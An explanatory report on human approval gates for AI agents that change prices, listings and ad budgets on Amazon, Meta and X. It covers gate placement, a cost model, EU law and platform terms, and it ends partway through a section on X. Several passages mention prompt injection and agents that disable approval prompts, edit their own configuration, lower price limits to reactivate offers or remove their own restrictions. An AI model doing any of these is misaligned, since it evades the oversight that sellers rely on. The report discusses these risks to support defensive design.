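# Human approval of consequential actions by AI agents on online platforms

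## What an approval gate is and how it can prevent harm

An AI agent is software built on a language model that carries out actions through tools, whereas a plain chatbot only answers questions. Businesses now use agents to edit product listings, change prices, run advertising and alter account settings on third-party platforms. These platforms are marketplaces, advertising systems and other online services that are not run by the agent's user or, usually, by its maker. An approval gate holds an agent's proposed action until an authorised person approves it. Gates are meant for consequential actions, meaning those that are costly, far-reaching or hard to undo.

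The harm may be operational, affecting how a business runs (wrong prices, wasted advertising money, lost data), or account-level, affecting the account itself (suspension, hijacking, loss of access). A gate prevents either kind only if the harmful action is sent to a person for review, the person notices what is wrong with it, and their refusal stops it.

### How agents reach a platform, and on whose authority

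An agent can use a platform through a browser, reading the screen and clicking as a person would. It can also call the platform's API, the set of commands the platform offers to other software, or use an MCP server, which offers the platform's functions to agents as tools through an open standard called the Model Context Protocol. The AI client is the application in which the user talks to the agent, such as Claude Desktop or ChatGPT. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the language model can find and call tools by itself, based on the user's request and its understanding of the context.

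Those calls rely on the user's authority, usually granted through OAuth, a standard that lets a person authorise one program to act on another service without handing over a password. The user signs in and agrees on a consent screen. An authorisation server then issues a token, which the authorised program, called the client, attaches to its requests. Model Context Protocol (2026) describes the client as acting "on behalf of a resource owner", who in this case is the user. The token's permissions are called scopes. Meta, for example, offers a Read scope and a Manage scope on its MCP servers, and users can revoke either at any time. Manage gives a form of write access, which is permission to change things rather than read them.

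Scopes are coarse. The scope "files.read", the example in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), does not specify the purpose of the task, how many calls the agent may make or when the permission should lapse. A seller who grants write access to prices so that an agent can discount forty winter coats also lets it reprice the whole shop. Meta warns users that an agent can directly call anything their scopes allow, even when it is following malicious instructions hidden in a web page or document it has read (an attack known as prompt injection). The platform's terms bind the user as well as the agent acting for them. Consent at sign-in is therefore a standing permission, given once for a whole class of future actions, and an approval gate is meant to let the user decide on some of those actions individually.

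Approval gates are harder to apply to browser agents. South (2025) points out in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, that an agent controlling a visual interface bypasses the authorisation controls built for APIs and often acts indistinguishably from the user. If a platform cannot distinguish the agent from the account's owner, it cannot hold the agent's actions for the owner's approval. South proposes replacing this impersonation with delegated authority, under which the agent proves what it is authorised to do and can be identified as separate from the user.

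### The steps of a gate

Suppose a seller with 4,000 listings asks an agent to bring prices into line with a supplier's new list. The agent works out 4,000 new prices and misplaces the decimal point in 300 of them, so that a $49.90 lamp is about to go on sale at $4.99. With a gate in place, things would go like this:

1. The agent proposes the action: a call to the pricing tool, with the 4,000 listings and their new prices as inputs. Nothing in the shop has changed yet.
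2. Software applies a rule to the proposal to settle whether it needs approval.
3. The seller, or an employee with the authority to set prices, sees the proposed change.
4. That person approves or refuses it.
5. If the answer is yes, the system carries out the change and logs what ran, who approved it and when.

How well the gate works depends largely on the rule in step 2. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which "deny" rules block dangerous actions, "allow" rules permit low-risk ones, and a person decides the rest. The rules sort actions by reversibility (whether they can be undone) and impact (how much damage they would do if wrong). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a more mechanical version, in which the agent must ask for approval when its estimated chance of success falls below a threshold, when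 the action is on a list of irreversible ones, or when the action's cost exceeds the agent's autonomous spending limit.

The seller's price update could pass all three tests without triggering a request for approval. An agent that has misread a decimal point may still be confident, a price is easy to change back, and changing it costs nothing. The update is dangerous because of how much it changes at once, so the rule would also need a limit on something like the number of listings affected or the size of the largest change.

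Step 3 can fail too, even when the seller is conscientious. Suppose the 3,700 correct prices each fall by 2% and the 300 wrong ones by about 90%. A summary screen would show an average cut of 8.6%, which looks like a modest sale. A table sorted by size of change would put the 300 errors at the top. If the seller checks 20 rows at random, the chance of finding at least one error is about 79%. But if the screen shows only the first 20 rows and the errors are all in one product category further down, the seller will see none of them.

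The gate can also fail between steps 4 and 5. If the agent can recalculate the prices after the seller approves them, it could apply prices the seller never saw. A sound gate makes the approval valid only for the exact inputs shown on the screen and requires a new approval if they change.

### Where a gate can sit

The easiest place to put an approval gate is in the agent's instructions, where the seller can write "ask me before changing any price." This works on any platform and needs no one else's cooperation. But no instruction, however it is worded, can block the pricing tool, so the gate relies on the same model that misplaced the decimal point to stop and ask. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) found that ten models all asked less often when carrying out a task than when judging a proposed action, though the three models tested on explicit written rules followed them almost perfectly.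 "Check with me if it seems important" is therefore a much weaker gate than a flat rule about prices.

A gate in the AI client is firmer, because the client sends the tool call and can withhold it. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a person "SHOULD" always be able to deny a tool call, and that clients should ask for confirmation of sensitive operations and show the user the inputs before sending them. In technical standards, "should" marks a recommendation, not a requirement, and the protocol mandates no particular way of involving the user, so a client that never prompts can still conform.

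Client gates have weaknesses of their own. The user can often turn them off. The permission settings of Claude Code, a coding agent, range from prompting for everything dangerous to no gates at all, according to *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*. The agent may be able to turn them off as well. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), which describes a system for running scientific workflows with coding agents, reports that use of the system led to a rule that writes outside the user's project folders always require approval, because an unprompted edit to the agent's own configuration could alter its permissions. The client also has to know which tools are dangerous, and it cannot safely rely on a tool's own description; the Model Context Protocol requires clients to treat such descriptions as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Finally, a client gate covers only actions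 that pass through that client, so an agent that also holds an API key for the shop could use it to act without approval.

A gate on the platform's server applies whichever client the seller uses and whatever instructions the agent was given. Scopes record what the user consented to, but, as *Overlaying Governance* (2026) explains, the server that holds the resource still decides whether to carry out a request. MCP servers must implement access controls, and they may pause a tool call to request more input. The answer comes back through the client, however, so the server relies on the client to have asked a human.

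Approval outside the agent's channel avoids this problem. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a flow in which the agent's request goes to the identity provider (the service that vouches for who the user is), which sends a prompt to a device the user has already registered. The agent receives a token only after the user approves the request on that device. A platform can also place the hold on what the agent creates, as Meta and X do by keeping ads created by an agent paused.

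Server gates are the strongest of these, but the platform has to build them into every route an agent can use. A hold on API requests does not stop a browser agent unless the platform applies the same hold to requests from the web page. An "Are you sure?" button does not count as a gate, because an agent in the user's session can click it.

### One action, a batch or a class

If the seller had to approve each of the 4,000 prices separately, at ten seconds each, it would take about eleven hours, and nobody would do it attentively. South expects that as agents spread, users will face thousands of authorisation requests and start approving them by reflex.

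With batch approval, the seller makes one decision about the whole price update. This is quick, and the seller can see patterns that would be hard to spot in separate prompts. For example, 300 prices all falling by 90% are hard to miss in a sorted table. But if the seller can only approve or reject the whole batch, rejecting 300 bad prices also delays 3,700 good ones, which gives a seller in a hurry a reason to approve everything. A better screen would let the seller remove the bad rows and approve the rest.

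Approving a class of actions means deciding in advance which kinds may run. In *PegasusAI Studio*, for example, the middle setting lets the agent read logs and documentation and make edits inside the user's own workflow and data folders without approval. Other state-changing actions need confirmation, and submitting a workflow always does, even for users who have switched off prompts for routine commands. A higher setting, "autopilot", removes confirmation altogether. A seller might likewise let the agent read sales figures and rewrite descriptions freely but require approval for every price change. The drawback is that the person judges the class before seeing any of the actions in it. If the seller had pre-approved "updates from the supplier's list", all 300 errors would have gone live.

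### Spending caps, price limits and undo

People sometimes group other safeguards with approval gates, but none of these has a person review an action before it happens. A spending cap stops an agent's spending at a fixed sum, whether the money went on good advertisements or bad ones. A price limit rejects any price below a floor, or any change beyond a set percentage. A price limit is the better tool for the seller's decimal-point errors, because a rule against cuts of more than half would have blocked all 300 at once without anyone having to review them. That rule would not catch a lamp repriced at $39.90 that should have been $44.90.

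Undo can only correct an action after the agent has taken it. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes approval before execution from review afterward, when a person inspects the result. Undo also helps only if someone notices the error. The seller can restore the old prices in a minute, but cannot so easily take back the orders that customers placed overnight. A seller would probably want a price limit, undo and an approval gate together, because the limit would block gross errors and leave the approver with fewer and subtler cases to check.

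### When a gate is worth its cost

The share of harm that a gate stops is a product of three numbers:

share of harm stopped = r × s × h

Here r is coverage, the share of harmful proposed actions that go to a person for approval; s is detection, the share of those that the person refuses; and h is enforcement, the share of refused actions that the refusal in fact prevents. Because they multiply, a strong link cannot make up for a weak one. A flawless reviewer who sees a tenth of the harmful actions stops at most a tenth of them. (This treats all harmful actions as equally bad. A gate that catches the big losses and misses the small ones does better than the product suggests.)

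Reviews cost time, so the net benefit of a gate for each action the agent proposes, reviewed or not, is

net benefit = e·r·s·h·L − q·c

where e is the share of proposals that are harmful, L the average loss from a harmful one, q the share of all proposals that go to a person and c the cost of one review. As an illustration, with invented numbers, let 2% of proposals be harmful at an average loss of $500. The gate sends 30% of all proposals to a person, including 90% of the harmful ones, each review costs $2, and every refusal holds. If the person refuses 60% of the harmful proposals they see, the gate stops 54% of the harm. It saves $5.40 per proposal and costs $0.60, a gain of $4.80. If the person refuses only 5% of them, the saving falls to $0.45 and the gate loses $0.15 on every proposal. It breaks even at a detection rate of just under 7%.

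That threshold is low, and with losses this large, even a fairly inattentive reviewer is worth having. But only 6% of the proposals that arrive for approval are harmful, and a reviewer who learns that nearly all of them should be approved may well stop reading them. Anthropic's data on approvals are relevant to how far detection falls in practice.

Sending every proposal to a person doesn't help either. It raises coverage from 90% to 100%, but it also raises the cost of review from $0.60 to $2.00, so the gain drops from $4.80 to $4.00 even if the reviewer stays just as alert. The reviewer seems unlikely to stay as alert with more than three times as many prompts. If detection fell to 20%, the gain would be zero.

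The formula leaves out the costs of delay and of wrongly refusing good actions. A price cut meant to match a rival's weekend sale is worth little if it waits for approval until Monday. In the example, harmless actions under review make up 28.2% of all proposals. If the reviewer refuses one in twenty of those, and each would have been worth $20, the refusals cost another $0.28 per proposal. The gate still has a net benefit with an attentive reviewer, but its net loss with an inattentive one nearly triples.

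### What the law requires

Most approval gates on agents' actions on platforms exist because the platform's terms require them or because a developer built them into the client or server. The obvious candidate for a legal duty is the human-oversight requirement in the European Union's AI Act, but it applies to very few of the actions this report covers.

The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act has no separate category for agents, but its definitions cover them. However, the oversight duty in Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems. Apart from certain regulated products and their safety components, a system is high-risk only if its intended purpose is on a closed list of uses. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) sets out this list, which covers eight areas: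 biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The list does not include repricing lamps, editing listings or running an ordinary advertising campaign.

Job advertisements are the main exception. The European Commission's draft guidelines classify a system as high-risk if it places targeted job advertisements on social media using criteria such as age or education, because it affects who learns of a vacancy. General advertising for an employer, with no particular vacancy, is not included. The maker of a general-purpose advertising agent might still be covered, because the Commission considers that a system may count as intended for high-risk uses if its maker presents it as broadly applicable without consistently excluding them. This reading is broad, though the guidelines are non-binding even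 once final. Adding an approval gate does not exempt a provider, since human involvement has no effect on whether a listed use is high-risk.

The duty does not apply yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements for the listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Other EU laws may apply to an agent sooner, depending on what it does, so *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends that providers start by listing all of the agent's external actions.

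## Amazon: what the agent rules for sellers require

Because the law requires so little, sellers have to check each platform's terms to find out whether a person must approve an agent's actions. Amazon changed its terms in 2026 to cover agents, and the new rules mostly concern identification and access. Agents must identify themselves as agents and stop accessing Amazon's services when Amazon tells them to. Neither Amazon's announcement nor its recorded terms support the popular claim that it also requires human approval for large price changes and bulk listings.

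### The Agent Policy and the Agent Terms

The Business Solutions Agreement is the contract between Amazon and its sellers. The trade news site PPC Land (2026) reported that on 17 February 2026 Amazon told sellers on its forum that it would add an Agent Policy to this contract from 4 March. Amazon's *Business Solutions Agreement updates effective March 4, 2026* requires AI agents to identify themselves clearly as automated systems, comply with the Agent Policy at all times, and stop accessing Amazon's services if Amazon requests it. Amazon may also restrict agents' access "in certain instances", which it does not list. Any seller who continued selling after 4 March accepted the changes by doing so.

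The duty to stop could work as a safety control in an emergency. But Amazon, not the seller, decides when to use it, and the agent does not have to wait for anyone before it acts. If an agent publishes 300 wrong prices at midnight, a request to stop at nine in the morning would not undo the orders placed overnight.

The Agent Terms in Amazon's Conditions of Use have more detailed wording, but they cover Amazon's services in general, and the sellers' Agent Policy is a separate document whose wording may differ. ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, reproduces the clause as it stood on 11 August 2026 in *Agent Transparency and Technical Requirements*. An agent must give its name in the user-agent string, a line of text that software sends with every web request to identify itself. It must not disguise itself by imitating the speed or pattern of human typing and navigation,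 or by solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep software out. It must answer truthfully when a prompt is meant to determine whether it is a person or a computer. It also must not get around any measure that Amazon uses to block or limit agents. ConductAtlas' *Agent Transparency and Access Requirements* has the same wording from a month earlier.

These rules partly solve the problem South raised, that a platform often cannot distinguish a browser agent from the account's owner. An agent that obeys the Agent Terms is recognisable on every request, so Amazon could let it read sales figures freely but hold its price changes until the owner confirmed them. The recorded terms do not require such confirmation. They also rely on agents to label themselves, and Amazon has to catch those that do not.

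Amazon has taken action against other companies' agents. In November 2025 it sued Perplexity, an AI search company, alleging that agents in its Comet browser had covertly accessed Amazon's marketplace. According to PPC Land, the complaint referred to the burdens and costs that such traffic imposed on Amazon's advertising systems. In September 2026 Amazon blocked Muse, a Meta agent that shops on users' behalf. *Amazon's new plugin lets sellers manage their entire e-commerce business with AI* (Wheatley, 2026) reports Amazon's explanation that outside agents must identify themselves and follow its website's rules. Both disputes were about agents that shop, not agents that sell, and neither was over an agent acting without its user's approval.

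Losing the account would be worse for a seller. Under the seller agreement as of February 2025, before the Agent Policy, Amazon could immediately suspend or terminate an account if the seller had not cured a material breach within seven days of a notice. If that clause still applies, a seller could lose the account for using a repricing tool that conceals its identity as an agent, even if every price it sets is correct. Approving each price by hand would not cure the breach, which is in how the tool connects to Amazon.

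Amazon has separate terms for solution providers, the companies whose software works on sellers' accounts through its Selling Partner API (SP-API). Amazon's *Announcement for Policy Update* describes changes to these terms from 25 August 2026, including a clarification that actions taken on behalf of customers must be accurate, complete and policy-compliant. This duty concerns results, so a provider could meet it with an approval gate, automatic checks or very good software. The notice does not mention human approval. Shopify's and eBay's contracts, by contrast, require human review of some actions.

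### Which software counts as an agent

Several sellers replied to the February announcement with questions about its scope. One pointed out that "automated software" could cover the software they used to fetch pending orders and send tracking numbers back to Amazon. The same seller asked whether Amazon had told software providers about the changes, since the providers would have to do most of the work. Another asked whether GETIDA, a service that claims reimbursements from Amazon for sellers, would count as an agent, and whether using it could put sellers in breach. A third noted that the link to the Agent Policy led to the wrong page. When PPC Land published its report, it found no official answer to the GETIDA question in the thread. It also found no threshold in the announcement for how much automation makes a program an agent.

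The general Agent Terms suggest a wide reading. ConductAtlas summarises them as covering any software or service that takes autonomous or semi-autonomous action on Amazon's services, and a script that fetches orders every ten minutes would seem to fit. If so, the burden on the provider is probably light, since it would have to label its requests and answer honestly when challenged. But the seller cannot do this for the provider and may not know whether the provider has.

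### The claim about 20% and 500 listings

Digital Applied's *Amazon AI Agent Policy* (2026), an article by a marketing agency, describes a much more demanding policy. In the agency's account, a person must authorise any automated change that moves a price by more than 20% in 24 hours, any batch of 500 or more listings, and any change to the account's configuration. The 20% limit applies to the net change over the day, so several small changes can add up to a violation. The seller must also keep a record of each authorisation. If this were accurate, Amazon's contract would require human approval, with numerical thresholds for when it applies.

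Amazon's announcement has none of these thresholds. It is short, but it includes details as minor as the replacement of references to the "Developer Site" with "Solution Provider Portal", so it is unlikely that Amazon would have left out a daily limit on automated repricing. The recorded Agent Terms have no thresholds for prices or listings either. The August notice to solution providers requires a 15-minute screen lock and a 30-minute lockout after ten failed logins, but it has no figure for price changes or batch sizes. Other trade summaries, including Canopy Management's and EcomCrew's *Amazon Just Banned AI Agents From Its Seller Platform*, list the same three duties as Amazon, though EcomCrew's title wrongly describes the rules as a ban.

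The agency's article is dated 15 March 2026, but it describes a 90-day transition window as having "ended in June 2026" and enforcement as already active. Perhaps somebody revised the text without updating the date, but Amazon's announcement has no transition window, only an effective date of 4 March. The agency also attributes to Amazon a statement that further guidance on agents would follow, but the announcement contains no such statement. The article quotes no Amazon text for any of its thresholds, and it ends by offering readers help with compliance.

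The Agent Policy may contain limits that Amazon chose not to announce. But the thresholds are at most one agency's advice until someone finds them in an Amazon document.

These thresholds are reasonable as advice. A 20% rule would have sent all 300 decimal-point errors in the earlier example to a person, since each cut the price by about 90%. But the thresholds leave gaps. An agent that cut the price of a $49.90 lamp by 19% a day would never need approval, and after five days the lamp would cost $17.40. An agent could also create 4,000 listings without approval by submitting them in nine batches of fewer than 500.

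Mistaking the advice for Amazon's rule is riskier, because a seller who believes that Amazon polices price changes above 20% may see little need for their own human checkpoint. Even in the agency's account, the seller's workflow must include that checkpoint, so a seller who assumed that Amazon would hold the price would have none.

### What Seller Assistant shows the seller

Amazon's own agent, Seller Assistant, does ask for approval. It is built into Seller Central, the website where sellers manage their accounts. In September 2025 Amazon enabled it to plan and to take action "with a seller's permission". Its work includes monitoring account health, fixing listings that break a policy, preparing shipments, recommending price cuts on slow-moving stock and coordinating promotions. Because Amazon runs both the agent and the marketplace, it can build in the approval step itself instead of relying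 on an outside developer to add one.

EcommerceBytes' *Amazon AI Agent Can Reason, Plan, and Help Sellers Take Action* describes an Amazon demonstration in which a seller asks for help with a violation on a product listing. Seller Assistant explains that the listing was flagged under Amazon's pesticide policy, confirms with the seller that the product is not a pesticide, and identifies the problem as a claim that the product's mesh netting "eliminates mosquitos". It suggests a replacement and, once the seller approves, updates the listing and shows both the old and new text. This approval is easy because the seller has only one sentence to check, about a product they know, and can see the old wording if they want to restore it.

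Amazon's other examples are harder for sellers to check. Before a seasonal peak, Seller Assistant prepares a plan for the seller's top products and, "once approved", coordinates the promotions, inventory adjustments and marketing launches. Because a single approval covers many actions, a seller could agree with the plan as a whole and still miss a wrong discount on one product.

To help with this, Amazon has added a visual workspace called the canvas, where sellers can look at their data and test scenarios before they act. Westmoreland (2026), the Amazon vice president responsible, writes in *Amazon gives sellers an even smarter Seller Assistant and a new plugin* that every suggestion comes with reasoning the seller can evaluate. This reasoning is more useful for catching a bad plan than for catching a mistake in carrying out a good one. An agent could give a sensible reason for changing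 a price, such as matching the supplier's new price list, and still put the decimal point in the wrong place.

Who gives the approval also matters. Amazon at first limited Seller Assistant to an account's primary user, typically the owner or administrator, and later opened it to secondary users in its US, German and Indian stores. A business with several users now has to decide which actions each of them may approve.

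Amazon's *Seller Assistant* page states that sellers accept its recommended actions more than 90% of the time. The page does not explain how Amazon calculated the figure, and Rijo (2026) points out in *Amazon's Seller Assistant gains 24/7 pricing and restocking workflows* that Amazon's latest user numbers also come without a method. The rate may well show that sellers like the product, as Amazon suggests, but it is nearly useless as evidence of whether approval gates stop harmful actions. Suppose 2% of recommendations are harmful and sellers refuse 10% of all recommendations. The refusals could include every harmful recommendation or none of them, so sellers could be catching anywhere from 0% to 100% of the harmful ones. To narrow that range, Amazon would have to publish how often sellers refuse recommendations that turn out to be harmful.

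### Whether permission can be standing

Until September 2026, Seller Assistant acted when a seller asked it to. A seller could tell it to adjust the price of a product, for example, and it would make the change with permission. On 23 September Amazon introduced workflows, automations that run continuously, even when the seller is not logged in. Westmoreland argues that checking stock levels and competitors' prices is repetitive, and that sellers shouldn't have to remember to ask every time. Workflows can "execute routine tasks like restocking and pricing adjustments" within guardrails that the seller defines and with a full audit trail.

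Accounts of the launch differ on whether a person still approves each action. Rijo reports Amazon as saying that a person approves actions before they happen. NDTV Profit's *Amazon Upgrades Seller Assistant With AI Automation, Launches Plugin* reports that a workflow either makes recommendations or takes actions, depending on the permissions the seller has set. These accounts are consistent if "approval" includes permission that the seller gave when setting up the workflow. That seems the likelier reading, because a workflow that reprices products overnight could do little if each change had to wait for the seller's approval in the morning. So sellers can apparently give standing permission if they choose. Workflows are optional, as CNA's *Amazon rolls out new agentic AI for third-party sellers* notes, and a seller who prefers to decide case by case can limit them to recommendations.

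A seller who grants standing permission relies on guardrails to prevent mistakes and on the audit trail to work out afterwards what went wrong. The audit trail prevents nothing by itself, so prevention depends on how well the seller anticipated problems when setting the guardrails. For example, an agent told to match the lowest competitor's price could copy a competitor's decimal-point error if the seller hadn't planned for one.

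The same launch opened Seller Assistant to outside AI clients through a plugin, first for Amazon's own assistant, Quick, and in beta for Anthropic's Claude. Sellers in Amazon's US stores can use it to change prices and update listings without opening Seller Central. Amazon's promise is firmer here. Wheatley reports that sellers choose which data the plugin can access and approve each action before it goes ahead. Neither Wheatley nor NDTV Profit reports whether the approval step runs on Amazon's servers or in the client. The location matters because users can often switch off a client's approval prompts.

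Amazon also has a feature that treats a brand owner's silence as consent. *Use new dashboard to view changes to your brand's product detail pages* describes AI-generated suggestions for brand owners whose listings appear to contain incorrect or policy-violating content. The owner can approve a suggestion, or disagree and submit feedback. If the owner does neither within 14 days, Amazon publishes the change, so the process is closer to a notice period than to an approval requirement. One seller in the February thread had complained that sellers cannot scrape their own listings to find Amazon's errors, but the dashboard does show Amazon's changes from the past 60 days.

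### Price limits and suspected errors

Amazon has controls that could stop a $49.90 lamp from selling at $4.99, but they work without anyone's approval. A seller can set a minimum and maximum price for a product, and Amazon deactivates the offer if its price falls outside that range. Amazon may also deactivate an offer when its systems detect a possible pricing error. The offer stays inactive until the seller corrects the price or, if the range was wrong, changes the limits.

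If the minimum price were $35, an agent's price of $4.99 would take the lamp off sale. This is better than selling it for a tenth of its price, but the seller still loses the profit from normal sales. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of the 300 wrongly priced products normally sells two units a day at $49.90 and costs the seller $40 per unit, including fees. Deactivation would cost the seller about $5,900 a day in lost profit. Selling the same quantity at $4.99 would lose about $21,000 a day, and a 90% discount would surely attract far more buyers than usual. An approval gate with an attentive reviewer would avoid both losses, because the old prices would stay in force while the new ones awaited approval.

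Price limits apply to the four-thousandth price exactly as they did to the first, whereas a human reviewer gets tired. They also apply whether the price came from an agent, a spreadsheet or the owner. But a range of $35 to $60 would still allow the lamp to be listed at a mistaken $39.90, and a narrower range would take products off sale during legitimate promotions.

Price limits are part of the listing data, so an agent with write access to listings may be able to change them. If an agent tasked with making the shop match the supplier's list finds 300 offers deactivated for being priced below the minimum, it might lower the minimum to reactivate them. A seller could prevent this by requiring approval for every change to a price limit. Limits change much less often than prices, so the reviewer would see few enough requests to read each one properly.

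## Meta and X: advertisements that an agent creates stay paused

Amazon's rules for outside agents largely leave it to sellers to check what an agent does, but Meta and X have built one check into their advertising systems. When an agent creates a campaign through either company's MCP server, the campaign starts paused and spends nothing until it becomes active. But both companies give the agent a tool for activating campaigns, and neither describes any pause when an agent changes a campaign already running.

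### What Meta's server lets an agent do

Meta launched its ads AI connectors in open beta on 29 April 2026. According to PPC Land's *Meta opens its ad system to Claude and ChatGPT* (2026), Meta had never opened its advertising infrastructure to third-party AI systems to this extent. The connectors run on Meta's ads MCP server. Meta's *Ads MCP Server* groups the server's tools into seven categories, including creating and editing ads, managing product catalogs, running A/B tests and reading the log of changes to an ad account.

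On 16 July Meta opened the server to any developer with a Meta app (a program registered in Meta's developer system). Levitan and Patel (2026) explain in *Meta's ads MCP server is now available for developers* that a marketing platform or an in-house system can now offer these tools directly to its own users. Agencies and others who manage data for other businesses must first put their app through Meta's review. The main consequence for approval gates is that many more AI clients can now use the server, and some may have no confirmation prompts.

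Jon Loomer's *AI Connectors Might Put Your Clients at Risk*, written a few weeks after the April launch, warns that users can choose which business portfolios to connect but not individual ad accounts within them. A portfolio is the set of accounts and other assets that a business controls, so an agency employee who wants help with one client's campaigns may be giving the agent access to every client's account.

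### A new campaign at $200 a day

Meta organises advertising in three levels. A campaign contains ad sets, each with a target audience and an optimisation goal, and each ad set contains ads. Suppose the lamp seller asks an agent to set up a new campaign with a budget of $200 a day. With the tools in Meta's *Ad creation and management*, the work would go roughly like this:

1. The agent calls `ads_create_campaign`, and Meta's server creates an empty campaign, paused.
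2. The agent calls `ads_create_ad_set` with the audience and the $200 budget. The new ad set is paused too.
3. The agent calls `ads_create_creative` to supply the picture and text, then `ads_create_ad` to place the ad in the ad set, again paused.
4. The seller looks over the campaign in Ads Manager, Meta's website for advertisers, or asks the agent for a preview.
5. The seller activates everything in Ads Manager, or the agent does so with `ads_activate_entity`.

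Until step 5 the seller has spent nothing. If the agent entered a budget of $2,000 instead of $200, the mistake does no damage while the ad set is paused. The seller can also check the ad set on Meta's own screen instead of relying on the agent's summary. Passing Meta's ad review, which checks ads against its policies, doesn't launch the campaign either, because an ad that enters review paused comes out paused, according to Meta's 2024 guide *Best Practices*. If the seller forgets about the campaign, they lose some sales but no advertising money.

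Step 5 is weaker than it looks. Jon Loomer's *Meta Ads AI Connectors and Claude* tells advertisers that nothing goes live "without you flipping the switch in Ads Manager", but also that Claude can activate things on request. The tool list supports the second statement. Meta's server creates the campaign paused, and the client is supposed to make sure that a person agrees to start it. Meta says that "your AI client asks for confirmation before activation".

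Meta cannot count on every client to do this. The Model Context Protocol only recommends confirmation prompts, and Meta's *Get started* shows developers how to call the server from a command line with an access token, where no chat window can display a prompt. A script like this could presumably create the seller's campaign and activate it seconds later. Even when a client does ask, the user may not read the prompt. Anthropic has published data on this problem.

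Whether new campaigns stay paused also depends on how the agent connects to Meta. An agent can connect directly to the Marketing API, Meta's older interface for software. For that setup, *Meta Ads MCP ban* (Bello, 2026) advises advertisers to end every prompt with an instruction to leave new campaigns paused. Bello founded Porter Metrics, which sells a rival connector, but the advice is sensible. The pause in this setup is only an instruction, which the agent may not follow.

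Activating a campaign also doesn't prevent later changes to it. The seller might check the $200 budget and activate the campaign on Monday, and the agent could raise the budget to $2,000 on Tuesday.

### Raising a live budget from $50 to $500

Suppose the seller has a campaign running at $50 a day and asks the agent to increase the budget slightly. The agent raises it to $500 by calling `ads_update_entity`, which changes fields on an existing campaign, ad set or ad. Meta describes no paused state for this tool, and the sentence about confirmation doesn't apply because it concerns activation and this campaign is already active. The new budget can therefore take effect after a single call.

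A cautious client would still ask the seller before sending the call. But if the client doesn't ask, nothing in Meta's description of the tool suggests that the server will hold the change until a person approves it.

If the agent makes the change at 6 p.m. on Friday and the seller notices at 9 a.m. on Monday, the mistake runs for 63 hours. At an extra $450 a day, spent evenly, it costs about $1,180. A new campaign with the same wrong budget would cost nothing over the weekend if it stayed paused.

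Meta's other controls would probably miss the error too. Changing an ad's creative or targeting sends it back to ad review, but Meta states that changes to budgets, bids and schedules don't affect review status. Meta also limits software to four ad-set budget changes an hour, according to Bello. That limit would slow down an agent that keeps adjusting budgets, but it wouldn't prevent a single change from $50 to $500.

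An agent can change live advertising without editing the campaign, and keeping new campaigns paused doesn't prevent this. The agent can add people to a customer list or remove them from it, and an ad set that targets the list will then reach different people. It can also delete a custom audience, the group of people an advertiser has chosen to target.

The pause doesn't cover changes to existing campaigns, so it can prevent more harm when the agent mostly creates new ones. A business that is new to advertising will need many new campaigns, but most of the work in an established account is probably adjusting existing ones.

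Meta promises wider confirmation on a separate server for developers who build apps on its platforms. *Meta's developer MCP gains six tools that let AI agents create apps* (Rijo, 2026) reports that four tools added in October can change a developer's account, and that each asks for confirmation before it acts. They create an app, create a business portfolio, link the two, and add a use case such as WhatsApp messaging. In Meta's example conversation, the agent itself promises to ask before each change, so this confirmation may be no better enforced than the prompt before activation, but it covers every write tool on the list. Oddly, Meta promises a confirmation before an agent links an app to a portfolio but describes none before an agent multiplies an advertising budget by ten. Perhaps Meta thought that advertisers, who edit campaigns all day, would find constant prompts too disruptive.

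### Rules that forbid an action or require approval

Meta can block the $500 budget if the account owner sets up Ads MCP server rules, which define what an agent can do on a given ad account or catalog. Levitan and Patel give the example of an agent that may read performance data but not change budgets, campaigns or creative. Under that rule, the server should reject the call to raise the budget, whichever client sent it. The seller could still ask the agent for a recommendation and change the budget by hand.

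A flat prohibition is safe, but it gives up much of the benefit of having an agent. Levitan and Patel also mention a middle setting, in which a developer can start an account in a "read-only or approval-required posture" and widen the agent's permissions as confidence grows. This could be a very good gate if Meta's server holds each change until an authorised person agrees to it, because the gate would then cover edits to live campaigns as well as activations, and a carelessly built client could not skip it. If "approval-required" only means that the server tells the client to ask, the seller still has to rely on the client.

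The announcement doesn't make clear which of these Meta means. It refers developers to a best-practices guide for the supported rule types and recommended configurations, but doesn't specify the default rules, who may approve an action or what the approver sees. In the budget example, a person who sees "update ad set" with a long identification number will probably click yes, but someone who sees "$50 a day → $500 a day" has a fair chance of catching the mistake. The choice of approver matters most at agencies, where an employee runs the agent and a client pays for the advertising. If the employee can approve the agent's requests, the client relies on that employee to notice mistakes.

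Levitan and Patel recommend applying rules automatically when an account connects, so that there is "no gap between connection and correct guardrails." This suggests that accounts do not start with suitable rules, and presumably they lack them until the owner adds them.

At first, owners could set rules for only one account or catalog at a time, in Meta Business Suite. A new part of the Marketing API lets developers set them in bulk, but only for accounts that already have access to the rules in Ads Manager. This should help with the problem Loomer raised, because an agency that has to connect a whole portfolio could make every account read-only except the one the agent is meant to work on.

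With bulk control, a mistake in an agency's configuration code could loosen the rules for all its clients at once. An agent could also remove its own restrictions if its access token let it manage rules, so the agency should not give it that permission. The rules are part of the MCP server, and Meta's announcement does not extend them to agents that call the Marketing API directly. The announcement also does not mention the command-line tool that Meta released alongside the connectors. PPC Land (2026) reports that agents can use this tool to create, update and delete campaigns.

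According to Meta's *Business-to-Business Functions*, a second administrator may have to approve a grant of access to an ad account. Google Ads also uses this check.

### X's server

X launched its own ads server on 24 August 2026. Rijo (2026), in *X Ads MCP gives Grok and Claude Code 23 tools*, counted ten tools at launch that could change an account. The server now has 74 tools in total. X's equivalent of an ad set is a line item, which holds the budget and schedule. The server always creates campaigns and line items paused, and X promises that nothing spends money until it is "explicitly activated."

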